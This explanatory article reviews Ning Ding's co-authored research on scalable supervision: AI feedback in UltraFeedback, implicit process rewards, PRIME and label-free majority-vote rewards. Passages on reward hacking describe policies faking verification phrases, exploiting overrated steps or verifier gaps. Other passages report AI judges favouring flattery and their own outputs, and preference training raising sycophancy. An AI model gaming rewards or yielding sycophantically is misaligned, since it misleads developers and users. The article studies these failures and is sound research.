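# Ning Ding's research on scalable supervision: AI feedback, implicit process rewards and label-free rewards

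## The shortage of human labels that Ning Ding's papers try to overcome

Research on scalable supervision looks for ways to train language models that are not limited by the supply of human labour. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and then train it further to give responses that earn high scores. People have supplied many of those scores by comparing responses or working out correct answers in advance, which is slow and expensive. Ning Ding, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has co-written five papers since 2023 that try to get the scores from another language model, from final answers alone, or from agreement among a model's own answers.

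Ding (丁宁) earned his doctorate in computer science at Tsinghua in 2023, stayed as a postdoctoral researcher with Bowen Zhou, and is now an assistant professor in the Department of Electronic Engineering. According to Tsinghua University's *Ning Ding* page, he focuses on general reasoning models and their use in fields such as scientific innovation. A different Ning Ding, who writes his name with the same characters, is a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University and also works on large models.

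His part in the five papers varies. He was third author, and not among the five corresponding authors, when Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *UltraFeedback*, first posted in 2023, had the model GPT-4 rate responses in place of people. He and Ganqu Cui were the corresponding authors when Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, derived step-by-step scores from final answers. He was last author and a project lead when Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, built those scores into a training method called PRIME. With Zhou he was a corresponding author when Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, rewarded a model for agreeing with its own majority vote. He was last author, and a corresponding author with Zhou and Zhiyuan Liu, when He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale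 LLM Training?*, found that rewards a model draws from itself eventually collapse. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

Only Ding and Cui appear on all five papers. According to a Tsinghua University profile, Ding proposed the "Ultra" series of training data, which includes UltraFeedback and UltraChat. He is first author on UltraChat, a set of machine-written conversations, while Cui and Lifan Yuan share first authorship of UltraFeedback. Ding does not seem to have given a public interview or talk on this subject, or to have written about it alone, in English or Chinese. The opinions below are therefore those of groups of nine to 23 co-authors, and no particular sentence can safely be attributed to him.

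### How a reward trains a language model

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because mathematically it is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. For example, a prompt might ask how many bags a baker fills if she makes 4 trays of 12 rolls, sells 30 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 6. The policy writes several responses, picking each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to the probabilities it assigns. Each complete response is called a rollout. Some procedure scores the rollouts, and an update to the policy's parameters makes the high-scoring ones more probable and the low-scoring ones less probable. Reinforcement learning repeats this over many prompts.

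Here are four possible rollouts, with two kinds of label. A 1 means right and a 0 means wrong.

| Rollout | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Outcome label | Step labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 12 = 48 | 48 − 30 = 18 | 18 ÷ 6 = 3 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| B | 4 × 12 = 46 | 46 − 30 = 18 | 18 ÷ 6 = 3 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| C | 4 × 12 = 48 | 48 − 30 = 18 | 18 ÷ 6 = 4 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| D | 4 × 12 = 48 | 48 − 30 = 12 | 12 ÷ 6 = 2 | 0 | 1, 0, 1 |

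An outcome label records only whether a response ended in the right result. Rollout B gets a 1 because its two mistakes cancel out. A verifier is a procedure that produces outcome labels. For the baker's problem, it could be a few lines of code that compare the last number in the response with the 3 in an answer key; for a programming task, it could be a set of tests. In slides on the unsupervised-reward paper, He (2026) distinguishes such rule-based verifiers, which suit mathematics, physics and code, from model-based ones, which are used for creative writing and open questions. A rule-based verifier needs no person during training, but somebody has to write the answer key or the tests beforehand, and much of the later argument depends on that.

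A reward model is trained to score responses and can be used where no simple rule exists for scoring them. Its scores can guide training or selection. In best-of-N selection, a developer samples N responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to the whole response. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step or token, so it could in principle tell B from A.

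The difference matters because of how the update shares out credit. In the standard formulation, which Cui and colleagues use for PRIME, each step has an advantage, a number for how much better it did than some baseline:

$$A_t = \sum_{s=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,s-t}\, r(y_s) - b$$

Here $r(y_s)$ is the reward at step $s$, $T$ is the last step, $\gamma$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that can discount later rewards, and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average reward of all rollouts for the prompt. Training makes a step more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

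With outcome labels alone, every reward before the last step is zero. If $\gamma$ is 1, the formula reduces to $A = r(y_T) - b$, which is the same for every step. The four outcome labels in the table average 0.5, so each step of A and B gets +0.5 and each step of C and D gets −0.5. The update therefore makes the policy more likely to write 4 × 12 = 46, as B did, and less likely to write the two correct steps that C began with. Such errors tend to average out over many samples, but longer solutions need more samples. This is the credit assignment problem, and it is the main reason to score individual steps.

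Researchers differ on what a step's score should measure. It can be the step's correctness, as in the table, or the Q value, which is the expected outcome reward given everything written so far. Yuan and colleagues use the change in Q value from one step to the next. Suppose the policy solves the baker's problem half the time from the start, 70% of the time once it has written 48, and 90% of the time once it has written 18. The first two steps of C then score +0.2 each. The last step, which contains the mistake, reduces the chance of success to zero and scores −0.9.

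Finer scores bring their own risk of reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it stands for stays the same or falls. A reward model has only learned what good responses tend to look like. If careful solutions in its training data often contain the words "checking this step", a policy can learn to write those words without doing the check. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, warns that a policy rewarded for plausible-looking steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, the usual way of computing the advantage makes this worse because it adds up the scores of later steps, so errors in the PRM accumulate and the policy can exploit any step that scores too high.

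### What was scarce, from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, human preference data was scarce. Companies had already adopted learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate responses to the same prompt and a reward model learns from their choices, but researchers who worked with openly available models mostly had not. In the UltraFeedback paper, Cui and colleagues attribute the shortage to "time, labor, and human capability," and the sizes of the existing datasets show how little data there was. The largest human-made preference set in their comparison, from the company Anthropic, held 118,263 pairs of responses, and three of the other four held fewer than 20,000 each. Written critiques were scarcer still, with 1,317 in the one human-made set they list. The problem was chiefly money, which these researchers had less of than the large companies. GPT-4 could therefore help by being cheaper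 than human annotators, whether or not it judged better than they did.

Verifiable rewards later replaced preferences in much of the training for mathematics and code, but Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reasoning models trained this way still use large amounts of human feedback.

By late 2024 Ding's group had turned to step labels. Human annotators can write them, but that requires an elaborate pipeline, and other researchers had already found an automatic substitute. A policy samples several continuations from each step of a solution, and the share that reaches the right answer becomes the step's label. Yuan and colleagues calculate that a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step takes 10 × 8 = 80 extra solutions for one problem. In their experiments, gathering step data this way took 38.8 times the computation of training an ORM. The labels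 are also noisy. A weak policy often fails even from a good step, which then gets a low label. Passing a step whenever any continuation succeeds causes the opposite error, since one lucky slip like B's would mark 4 × 12 = 46 as correct.

So the shortage had changed. Producing a step label now took mostly computation, and the proposed remedy still assumed that someone had the right final answers.

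The shortage of labels was a bigger problem for PRIME, because it used step scores during training and not only to choose among finished responses. As a policy learns, it starts to write responses unlike those its reward model was trained on. The scores become unreliable on these responses, and the policy drifts toward whatever they overrate. Cui and colleagues therefore argue that the reward model must keep learning from fresh rollouts. It would then need new step labels in every round rather than only once, and the automatic method of producing them takes roughly ten times as many rollouts as sampling whole responses.

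They add that a "correct" step is hard to define, a problem that more money can't solve. Rollout D correctly divides 12 by 6, but the 12 was already wrong. In longer problems, a false start can even help by ruling out an approach that doesn't work. They report that the Chinese company DeepSeek reached similar conclusions and left PRMs out of its large-scale reinforcement learning.

Zuo and colleagues questioned outcome labels next, arguing in April 2025 that large-scale annotation for reinforcement learning was becoming "increasingly impractical" as tasks grew in number and complexity. They took up a call by the researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton for an "era of experience", in which systems would learn more from their own activity and less from human supervision. They give no figure for the cost of annotation, so their case is weaker than the one against step labels, where readers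 can check the multiplication. It is more persuasive for new and difficult problems than for school arithmetic, because textbooks already contain many arithmetic problems with answers.

In 2026, He and colleagues repeat that human supervision costs too much and add the missing reason, which is that reliable ground truth becomes "increasingly infeasible" to obtain as models reach or pass human expertise in specialised fields. Harder training problems have answers that are harder to obtain. Anyone can write the answer key for the baker's problem, but there may be nobody to hire, at any pay, for a question that defeats the best specialists. The UltraFeedback paper had already listed human capability among its limits, but it was referring to the knowledge of ordinary annotators, and GPT-4 was available as a more capable annotator for the price of the queries.

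This argument is weaker where a program can check an answer without knowing it in advance. A proof checker, for example, accepts a valid proof whether or not any expert could have found it. Matching a number against an answer key, however, requires the key to exist first. The 2026 paper studies tasks with checkable answers for which such keys are hard to get, and treats program-based checking as one of the more promising approaches.

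### Three meanings of "scalable"

All of these papers describe their methods as scalable, but the word covers three different claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

One claim behind the word "scalable" is that each label takes less money or computation to produce. Cui and colleagues put this claim first when they define the word for AI feedback, which a language model writes in place of a human. They say such feedback is easier to collect and expand, at lower cost. Step scores derived from final answers are scalable in this sense too, mainly because they save computation. Anyone can test the claim by counting dollars, rollouts or arithmetic operations.

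The same definition also includes the claim that labels improve as the labelling model becomes more capable, so replacing GPT-4 with a better model should yield better ratings from the same procedure. This is plausible, but it helps most when the labeller is stronger than the policy, and the strongest model has no stronger labeller. Zuo and colleagues have the policy produce its own labels by majority vote. They argue that larger models produce more accurate majority votes, and that the votes improve further as the policy improves during training. If that holds, the labels and the policy improve together, but a policy that is confidently wrong can also produce wrong labels and learn from them.

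The most ambitious claim is that models could improve without any limit set by humans. Zuo and colleagues write of "unbounded lifelong learning". He and colleagues compare this hope to pretraining, in which models gained ability from vast amounts of unlabelled text. Reinforcement learning without labels might extend that growth past the point where people can supply answers. Cheaper supervision does not by itself remove the limits, however. GPT-4's ratings cost little but contain GPT-4's errors. PRIME needs no step labels, but it can train only on problems for which a verifier exists. Majority voting needs no answer key, but the 2026 paper finds that it mostly strengthens what the model already favoured, so the model's starting knowledge limits its progress instead.

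The claim that training without human labels is not limited by human ability is also the hardest to test. To measure whether a model has improved on a problem, a researcher needs to know the answer. The TTRL experiments therefore use competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions with known answers, which the researchers withhold during training and then use for grading. This is a fair test of learning without labels, but it doesn't show whether the same rewards would work on problems that no person can solve.

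## Feedback from a language model in place of human raters

Whether GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback can replace human ratings depends on how closely they agree and on what a policy learns from the cases where they differ.

### From an instruction to a preference pair

Cui and colleagues gathered 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. The two largest shares came from FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks, and ShareGPT, a set of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Evol-Instruct and UltraChat supplied about 10,000 each, and the rest came from TruthfulQA and FalseQA, whose questions invite false answers. UltraChat, the forerunner of UltraFeedback, also provided a test set and UltraLM-13B, the policy in the experiments.

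For each instruction, the researchers drew four models at random from a pool of 17 and took one response from each. The pool ranged from GPT-4 and Google's Bard to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. It included several sizes of the same model, such as LLaMA2-Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so that the same style would appear in both good and bad responses. If every response in LLaMA2's style came from a strong model, a reward model could learn to reward the style instead of the quality.

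GPT-4 then rated every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (which includes admitting uncertainty) and helpfulness. Rating these separately reduces ambiguity, because a single question about overall quality leaves GPT-4 to decide what counts. Written standards for each score keep the scale consistent. The researchers also put all four responses into one query, because scores from separate queries vary at random, and required a written rationale for each score. In a further query for each response, GPT-4 took the role of a tutor, wrote a critique and gave an overall score from 1 to 10. The dataset contains over a million ratings of 255,864 responses, with a critique of each response.

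One user, for example, asked about the best time to take vitamin D supplements. The paper prints the four responses with their ratings for instruction-following:

| Response from | Approximate length | Rating | GPT-4's rationale, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 50 words | 3 | Gives a rule of thumb but lacks detail |
| GPT-4 | 100 words | 4 | Nearly complete, but could say more about individual factors |
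| UltraLM-13B | 190 words | 5 | Gives the consensus and considers individual factors |
| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | 290 words | 5 | Covers the question comprehensively |

To train a reward model, the researchers averaged each response's four ratings and built pairs in which the higher-scoring response was preferred. If the other three ratings followed the same order as these, GPT-4's response would rank above Falcon's and below the other two. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes a simpler version of the dataset that many developers use. It keeps one pair per instruction, the highest-scoring response and a random one of the other three. For this question, it might pair LLaMA2's list of tips with Falcon's two sentences.

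GPT-4 did not favour its own response here. The ratings rise with length, but one example can't show whether length itself or the added detail raised them.

### Large gains in chat, small gains in knowledge

In 2023 and 2024, the researchers tested the ratings by training a 13-billion-parameter reward model, UltraRM, on them. Its first task was to predict which of two responses a person had preferred, where guessing gives 50%. Across four human-labelled datasets, it was right 71.0% of the time, against 60.1% for the best earlier open reward model with results on all four. But UltraRM had also trained on human preferences from three of the four sources, and UltraFeedback supplied fewer than half of its training pairs. A version trained on UltraFeedback alone reached 66.8%, which is the better measure of what GPT-4's ratings contributed. On the fourth dataset, which neither version had trained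 on, the two scored almost the same (65.2% and 65.1%).

UltraRM was also good at choosing among responses. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's responses to those of an older OpenAI model. Single responses from UltraLM-13B won 76.5% of the time. The win rate rose to 84.6% when UltraRM picked the better of two responses, and to 91.5% when it picked the best of 16. The researchers then used UltraRM's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which raised UltraLM's average win rate on three chat tests from 52.9% to 69.7%. The retrained model won 86.3% of the time on AlpacaEval, less than with best-of-16, but it needs only one response per question.

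Its knowledge and reasoning barely changed. Its average score on nine benchmarks covering facts, common sense and reading comprehension rose from 63.3% to 64.3%. Cui and colleagues note that OpenAI had found much the same with human feedback. Later preference training has produced larger gains. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, found that it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a competition mathematics benchmark from 65.1% to 79.6%. The preference pairs came from newer and stronger models, so the one-point gain in 2023 probably reflects that experiment more than AI feedback in general.

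The group also trained UltraCM, a model that writes critiques. GPT-4 gave UltraCM's critiques an average score of 5.92 out of 7. This was close to the 6.17 for ChatGPT's model, gpt-3.5-turbo, and above the 5.41 for the best earlier open critic.

### Whether GPT-4 can stand in for people

GPT-4 supplied the training ratings and also judged the chat tests, so a policy that had only learned GPT-4's preferences would have scored well even if people didn't share them.

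To compare GPT-4's judgments with people's, Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of responses. Ties were allowed, so random answers would agree a third of the time. GPT-4 agreed with a single student 59.7% of the time on average, and the students agreed with each other about as often (54.7% to 58.1%). GPT-4 matched the students' majority verdict in 68.6% of cases, and the researchers conclude that it reflects collective preferences better than individual ones.

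That is reasonable as a statement about average accuracy, but training is also sensitive to the pattern of the errors, which an agreement rate of 60% does not show. If the students disagree at random, their errors tend to cancel out over thousands of pairs, but if GPT-4 consistently favors longer responses, the errors add up and encourage reward hacking.

The researchers' second check is more directly relevant to GPT-4's double role. For the 266 pairs on which the students had reached a majority, they compared the students' verdicts with those of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from another company. The table gives the win rates of the retrained UltraLM.

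| Judge | AlpacaEval | Evol-Instruct | UltraChat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% | 67.3% |
| Claude 3 | 95.1% | 59.6% | 73.5% | 76.1% |
| Students | 78.5% | 68.1% | 46.3% | 64.3% |

Cui and colleagues call the human results mostly consistent with GPT-4's, and the averages are only three points apart, but they hide larger differences on two of the tests. The students rated the policy higher than GPT-4 did on Evol-Instruct and much lower on UltraChat, where its lead over gpt-3.5-turbo (wins minus losses) was 39 points according to GPT-4 and 12 according to the students. Each test contributed at most 100 pairs, so these gaps are uncertain by several points, but they are too large to support the claim of consistency on individual tests. Claude 3 rated the policy higher than GPT-4 did on all three tests, so using a second AI judge did not bring the verdict closer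 to the human one.

The policy won more often than it lost on every test, even with human judges. An expert worked out the right answers to the reasoning questions, and the results closely matched the students' verdicts, whereas GPT-4 had underrated the policy. GPT-4 was therefore not simply favouring a model that had learned from it. But the researchers don't report a human win rate for UltraLM before the retraining, so the 16.8-point gain rests on GPT-4's judgment.

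They also admit that AI judges can be biased by a response's position in the query, its length and its style, that the dataset covers only single exchanges, and that they did not deliberately add conversations about safety. *Helpful or Safe?* tests the effect of that last choice on 500 pairs from the simpler version of the dataset. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the recorded preference 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, but a scorer trained to judge safety agreed only 45.2% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A developer who trains on these pairs adopts a particular balance between helpfulness and safety, probably without choosing it.

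### Errors and biases found later

Argilla, a company that makes data-annotation tools, found mistakes in the dataset that the paper had not reported. Some responses had harshly negative critiques but an overall score of 10 out of 10, a problem Argilla narrowed to about 2,000 examples. The four ratings, which are separate from the overall score, were not affected. But the developers of Zephyr, a popular open chat model, had used the overall score to pick preferred responses, and a response with a false 10 would usually be picked.

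When Argilla picked by the average of the four ratings instead, the preferred response changed in about half of the pairs. Two thousand faulty examples are far too few to explain that, so most of the changes must come from ties or from GPT-4 ranking the same responses differently under the two scoring methods. Yet the model Argilla trained on the new pairs performed much like Zephyr, with an AlpacaEval win rate of 91.4% against Zephyr's 90.6%. Either the responses in many pairs were close in quality, or AlpacaEval is too coarse to detect the difference.

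The other problem was contamination, meaning that test questions had got into the training data. One of the six sources of instructions, TruthfulQA, is also a benchmark. In a post titled *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, Nathan Lambert warned that Zephyr and other models trained on the dataset would probably get unrealistically high TruthfulQA scores. Cui and colleagues had removed 48 instructions that overlapped with their own three chat tests and had advised users to check for other overlaps.

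Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) later checked preference labels more systematically in *When Data is the Algorithm*, applying an independent reward model to five open preference datasets. In UltraFeedback and three of the others, the model agreed with the recorded preference in only 70–80% of pairs. Some of the disputed labels may be right, since reward models also make mistakes and some pairs are nearly identical. Still, the researchers built a mixture from all five datasets, filtered by preference order, prompt quality and task type, that beat the best single dataset with 30% fewer pairs.

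Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for consistent biases that an agreement rate doesn't measure. They had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature, such as length, jargon or agreement with the user, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. People and models then chose between the versions. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the more flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people. Across all features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

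Human labels have such biases too. In one human-labelled training set, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of two responses was formatted as a list, annotators had picked it 65.5% of the time. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that people and AI judges both favour long responses, though in different ways. Replacing human raters with a language model therefore exchanges one set of biases for another, and AI raters seem to favour flattery more than people do.

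Self-preference is a further bias that applies only to AI judges. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines it as a model's tendency to favour its own responses when it acts as judge. In UltraFeedback, the GPT models received the highest average ratings on all four aspects, but they were also the strongest models in the pool, so the ratings alone don't show how much of their lead came from merit and how much from self-preference.

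### Newer ways to make preference pairs

The procedure has stayed in use longer than the original ratings. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes an updated version in which GPT-4o rates four responses on the same four aspects, and some of the responses come from the model being trained. Developers of recent open models typically train on preference pairs made from such ratings before a stage that rewards checkable answers.

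Some of UltraFeedback's design choices have turned out to matter less than others. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compares training on UltraFeedback responses from strong, middling and weak models, and finds average scores within a point (57.3, 58.1 and 57.5). The choice of instructions made more difference. The number of ratings may also matter less than Cui and colleagues supposed. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had a reward model predict the quality of 30 responses to each prompt, then sent an AI judge only one pair, chosen for its large predicted gap in quality. They matched or beat earlier methods with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data, although generating 30 responses per prompt takes extra compute.

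Another method, delta learning, uses no judge. It pairs a response from a large model with one from a small model of the same family, and always labels the large model's response as preferred. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 used it successfully, but Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that it can increase sycophancy. They asked models factual questions, objected to the correct answers, and counted how often the models switched to wrong ones. For a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference training.

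About half of the training pairs came from delta learning, with Qwen3-32B as the preferred model and Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected one. The larger model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller. A policy trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, and swapping the labels reduced this to 0.6%. Yet Blank and colleagues found no pair in which a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, and filtering out as many as 60,000 suspect pairs had little effect. The policy had learned a behavioral difference between the two models that was spread thinly across the whole dataset.

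The other main set of pairs came from a procedure closer to UltraFeedback's, in which GPT-4.1 chose among responses from 23 models. Training on these pairs alone produced less than half the increase. Blank and colleagues suggest that using many models makes the policy less likely to pick up the tendencies of any single one. They expect some of the effect to remain, because an AI judge tends to favor responses from larger models, which often give in more readily.

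## Step-by-step rewards learned from final answers

The quality of AI feedback is limited by the model that gives it. In late 2024, Ding's group turned to a simpler signal and tried to derive a score for each step of a response from a single label saying whether the final answer was right. This would avoid generating the 80 or so extra solutions per problem that automatic step labeling can require.

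### Reading step scores from two language models

The method of Yuan and colleagues starts with two copies of one language model. One copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays fixed as the reference model. The other, $\pi_\theta$, learns from outcome labels. The score of a whole response $y$ compares the probabilities that the two models assign to it:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

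The constant $\beta$ sets the scale and was 0.05 in the experiments. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the score into a predicted probability that the response is right, and training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is large when that prediction disagrees with the outcome label $l$ (1 or 0):

$$L = -\big[\,l \log \sigma(r(y)) + (1-l) \log (1-\sigma(r(y)))\,\big]$$

To lower this loss, $\pi_\theta$ has to make correct responses more probable than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does, and incorrect ones less probable.

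The step scores then need no further training. A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The score therefore splits into one term per token, the implicit process reward:

$$r(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. A step's reward is the sum over its tokens. Take a response of just two tokens:

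| Token | Trained model | Reference model | Ratio | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | +0.035 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | −0.069 |

The second token makes the sum of the rewards negative (−0.035), so the PRM rates the response as slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total at any point also has a meaning. If $q_t$ is the sum of the rewards up to token $t$, then

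$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid y_{\le t})}\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

In words, this is an average of the final scores over every way the reference model could finish the response, with extra weight on high scores. If only one other second token is possible in the example, its probabilities must be 0.9 and 0.6, so that response totals +0.055. The reference model chooses the bad ending 40% of the time and the good one 60% of the time. The exponential average is therefore 0.05 × ln(0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 3) = 0.035, which is exactly the first token's reward. An ordinary average would be 0.019.

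A second proposition states that the running total lies between the ordinary average and the maximum of the final scores. These correspond to the two usual ways of labelling a step from sampled continuations. The average tends to score a step too low and the maximum too high, so Yuan and colleagues suggest that a value in between could be more accurate. It could also be less accurate than one of the two.

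Neither proposition shows that the step scores are accurate. The proof of the first uses only the fact that a model's next-token probabilities add up to 1, so the identity holds for any two language models with the same vocabulary, even if neither can do arithmetic. The identity also averages the PRM's own scores, which may be wrong. Any accuracy has to come from training, and only experiments can show whether the scores are accurate.

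### Choosing among finished solutions

The researchers built the training data by using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate eight solutions to each of about 33,000 maths problems, then checking the final answers. They tested the PRMs on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Three models of different strength generated 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each problem, and the PRM selected the solution whose weakest step scored highest. The researchers mainly compared their PRMs with Math-Shepherd, a 2023 method that labels steps by sampling continuations, which they reimplemented on the same data. They also tried replacing cross-entropy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of correct and incorrect responses.

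| Scorer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Implicit PRM, DPO | 50.4% |
| Implicit PRM, cross-entropy | 48.4% |
| Math-Shepherd, reimplemented | 47.8% |
| Reference model without PRM training | 45.8% |

A single solution was right 39.1% of the time on average, so more than half of the DPO version's improvement could be obtained from the reference model's own probabilities alone. Meta had already trained that model on preferences. The cross-entropy version beat Math-Shepherd by the equivalent of three questions out of 500, and by itself it did worse than taking the most common answer. Using its scores to weight the votes worked better than either method alone.

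The saving in cost is much clearer, since Math-Shepherd took 38.8 times the computation for a slightly lower score than the cross-entropy version.

Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels in a second stage of training did not help. The average across the nine test settings fell from 50.4% to 50.1%. (The paper misprints these as 49.3% and 49.2%.) Yuan and colleagues warn against concluding that step labels are useless, because these labels were noisy and a different training algorithm might have made better use of them.

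Learning to score solutions through DPO or cross-entropy training also made the model worse at writing them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 45.2% of MATH-500 before training, 25.8% after DPO and 28.6% after cross-entropy training. KTO, another training objective, raised its accuracy slightly, to 46.6%, but produced the worst PRM of the four objectives tested. A developer who wants both a good scorer and a good solver therefore probably needs two models.

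### How PRIME trains the policy and the PRM together

PRIME uses the implicit PRM during reinforcement learning. Cui and colleagues began with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and fine-tuned it on 230,000 solutions written by a larger Llama model. The result, Eurus-2-7B-SFT, supplied the starting point for the policy, the PRM and the reference model. Each round of training then has six steps:

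1. The policy writes four responses to each of 256 prompts.
2. A verifier marks the responses. A maths response gets 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise, while a program gets the fraction of tests that it passes.
3. A filter keeps only prompts with a success rate between 20% and 80%. For maths, this means that one, two or three of the four responses are right.
4. The PRM and the reference model produce a reward for every token. The PRM then updates its parameters using the same responses and the verifier's marks.
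5. The training program combines both kinds of reward into an advantage for each token.
6. The policy updates its parameters with a standard loss that limits how far it can move at once.

The advantage of token $t$ in response $i$ is

$$A_t^i = \sum_{s=t}^{|y^i|} \gamma^{\,s-t}\Big[r_\phi(y_s^i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\bar r_\phi(y^j)\Big] + r_o(y^i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_o(y^j)$$

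Here $r_\phi$ is the implicit process reward, $\bar r_\phi$ is its average over the tokens of a response, $r_o$ is the verifier's mark and $K$ is the number of responses per prompt. Both parts compare a response with the others to the same prompt. For the baker's problem, the outcome part gives each token +0.67 in rollouts A and B, and −0.67 in C and D. The process part can then distinguish the two correct steps in C from the mistake that follows.

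In the first round, the PRM is still identical to the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero and the rewards don't distinguish good steps from bad ones. The PRM later learns to distinguish them only from the policy's rollouts and the verifier's scores.

### Faster learning, with less certain gains at the end

PRIME reached a given training reward in 40% of the steps that the same algorithm needed with outcome rewards alone, hence the claim of 2.5 times the sample efficiency. Each step takes more computation because PRIME also runs and updates the PRM. The reported 6.9% improvement is also in training reward, which measures success on the training problems.

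On seven maths and coding benchmarks, PRIME averaged 41.0% after 240 training steps, against 36.9% with outcome rewards alone. Adding PRIME to three other reinforcement learning algorithms raised their averages by 1.7 to 3.6 points. All of these comparisons favour PRIME, but some of the tests are small and scores fluctuate during training. PRIME's own average was 36.8% at step 80 and 36.5% at step 160, before rising to 41.0% at step 240. It reached its final score of 43.9% after 592 steps, but the outcome-only run stopped at 240, so there is no outcome-only result at the same step count to compare with the final model.

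The paper reports the total gain on two sets of tests. The average rose by 15.1 points on all seven benchmarks, from 28.8% to 43.9%, and by 16.7 points on the five maths benchmarks, from 32.2% to 48.9%. Both gains come from the whole reinforcement learning stage. At step 240, outcome rewards alone had produced about two-thirds of PRIME's gain.

Cui and colleagues also compare their final model, Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba built from the same base model. Eurus averaged 43.9% on the seven benchmarks against 34.6% for Alibaba's model, but Alibaba's model specialises in maths and scored under 12% on both coding tests. On maths alone, Eurus averaged 48.9% against 43.8%, though Alibaba's model scored slightly higher on MATH-500 (79.8% to 79.2%). The claim that PRIME used a tenth of the data holds for the supervised examples (230,000 against 2.5 million). In reinforcement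 learning, PRIME used more problems than Alibaba (150,000 against 66,000) but generated four responses to each instead of 32.

The researchers tested the PRM itself in two ablations, experiments that change one part of the method. In the first, they trained a PRM in advance on 500,000 extra responses and then froze it. It was at first highly accurate at telling right rollouts from wrong ones, but became less accurate as the policy changed. PRMs that kept learning became more accurate, and the best results came from the one that started as a plain copy of the policy.

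The other ablation used the PRM as a value model, which predicts how well a partial response will turn out and supplies the baseline $b$. Plain outcome rewards averaged 36.0%, the PRM as a value model 36.6%, and the PRM as a source of rewards 37.8%. Cui and colleagues conclude that PRMs work better as reward models. Their formulas suggest that the extra 1.2 points come from $q_T$, the PRM's score for the whole response. Without discounting, the advantage is $r_o - q_{t-1}$ in the value version and $r_o + q_T - q_{t-1}$ in the reward version, so the two differ only by $q_T$, which is the same for every token. The gain therefore can't come from finer credit within a response, which is supposed to be the main benefit of step scores.

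When the researchers skipped the fine-tuning stage, training was faster but levelled off after about 50 steps, possibly because the responses had become less varied. The group followed this up in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, which relates performance $R$ to the policy's entropy $H$, a measure of its randomness, with the fitted equation $R = -a e^H + b$. Under this equation, performance reaches a ceiling of $b - a$ when entropy falls to zero. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) disputes how general this is, reporting that performance can keep improving without a loss of entropy and that the relationship varies greatly between tasks.

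### Reward hacking and the verifier

Cui and colleagues write that learning from fresh rollouts works by "fundamentally mitigating reward hacking". The experiment with the frozen PRM supports part of this claim, namely that a PRM that keeps learning is harder to exploit through responses unlike those in its original training data.

But accuracy in that experiment means agreement with the verifier, so it doesn't measure the verifier's mistakes. Rollout B, whose two errors cancel out, counts as correct for both the policy and the PRM. Accidents like this should matter little, since most solutions that begin with 4 × 12 = 46 will fail. Systematic gaps in the verifier are more serious. If the tests for a sorting program never include an empty list, programs that crash on an empty list will pass every time, and the PRM will learn to reward the code that leads to them. Updating the PRM more often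 won't correct this, because the verifier will keep making the same error.

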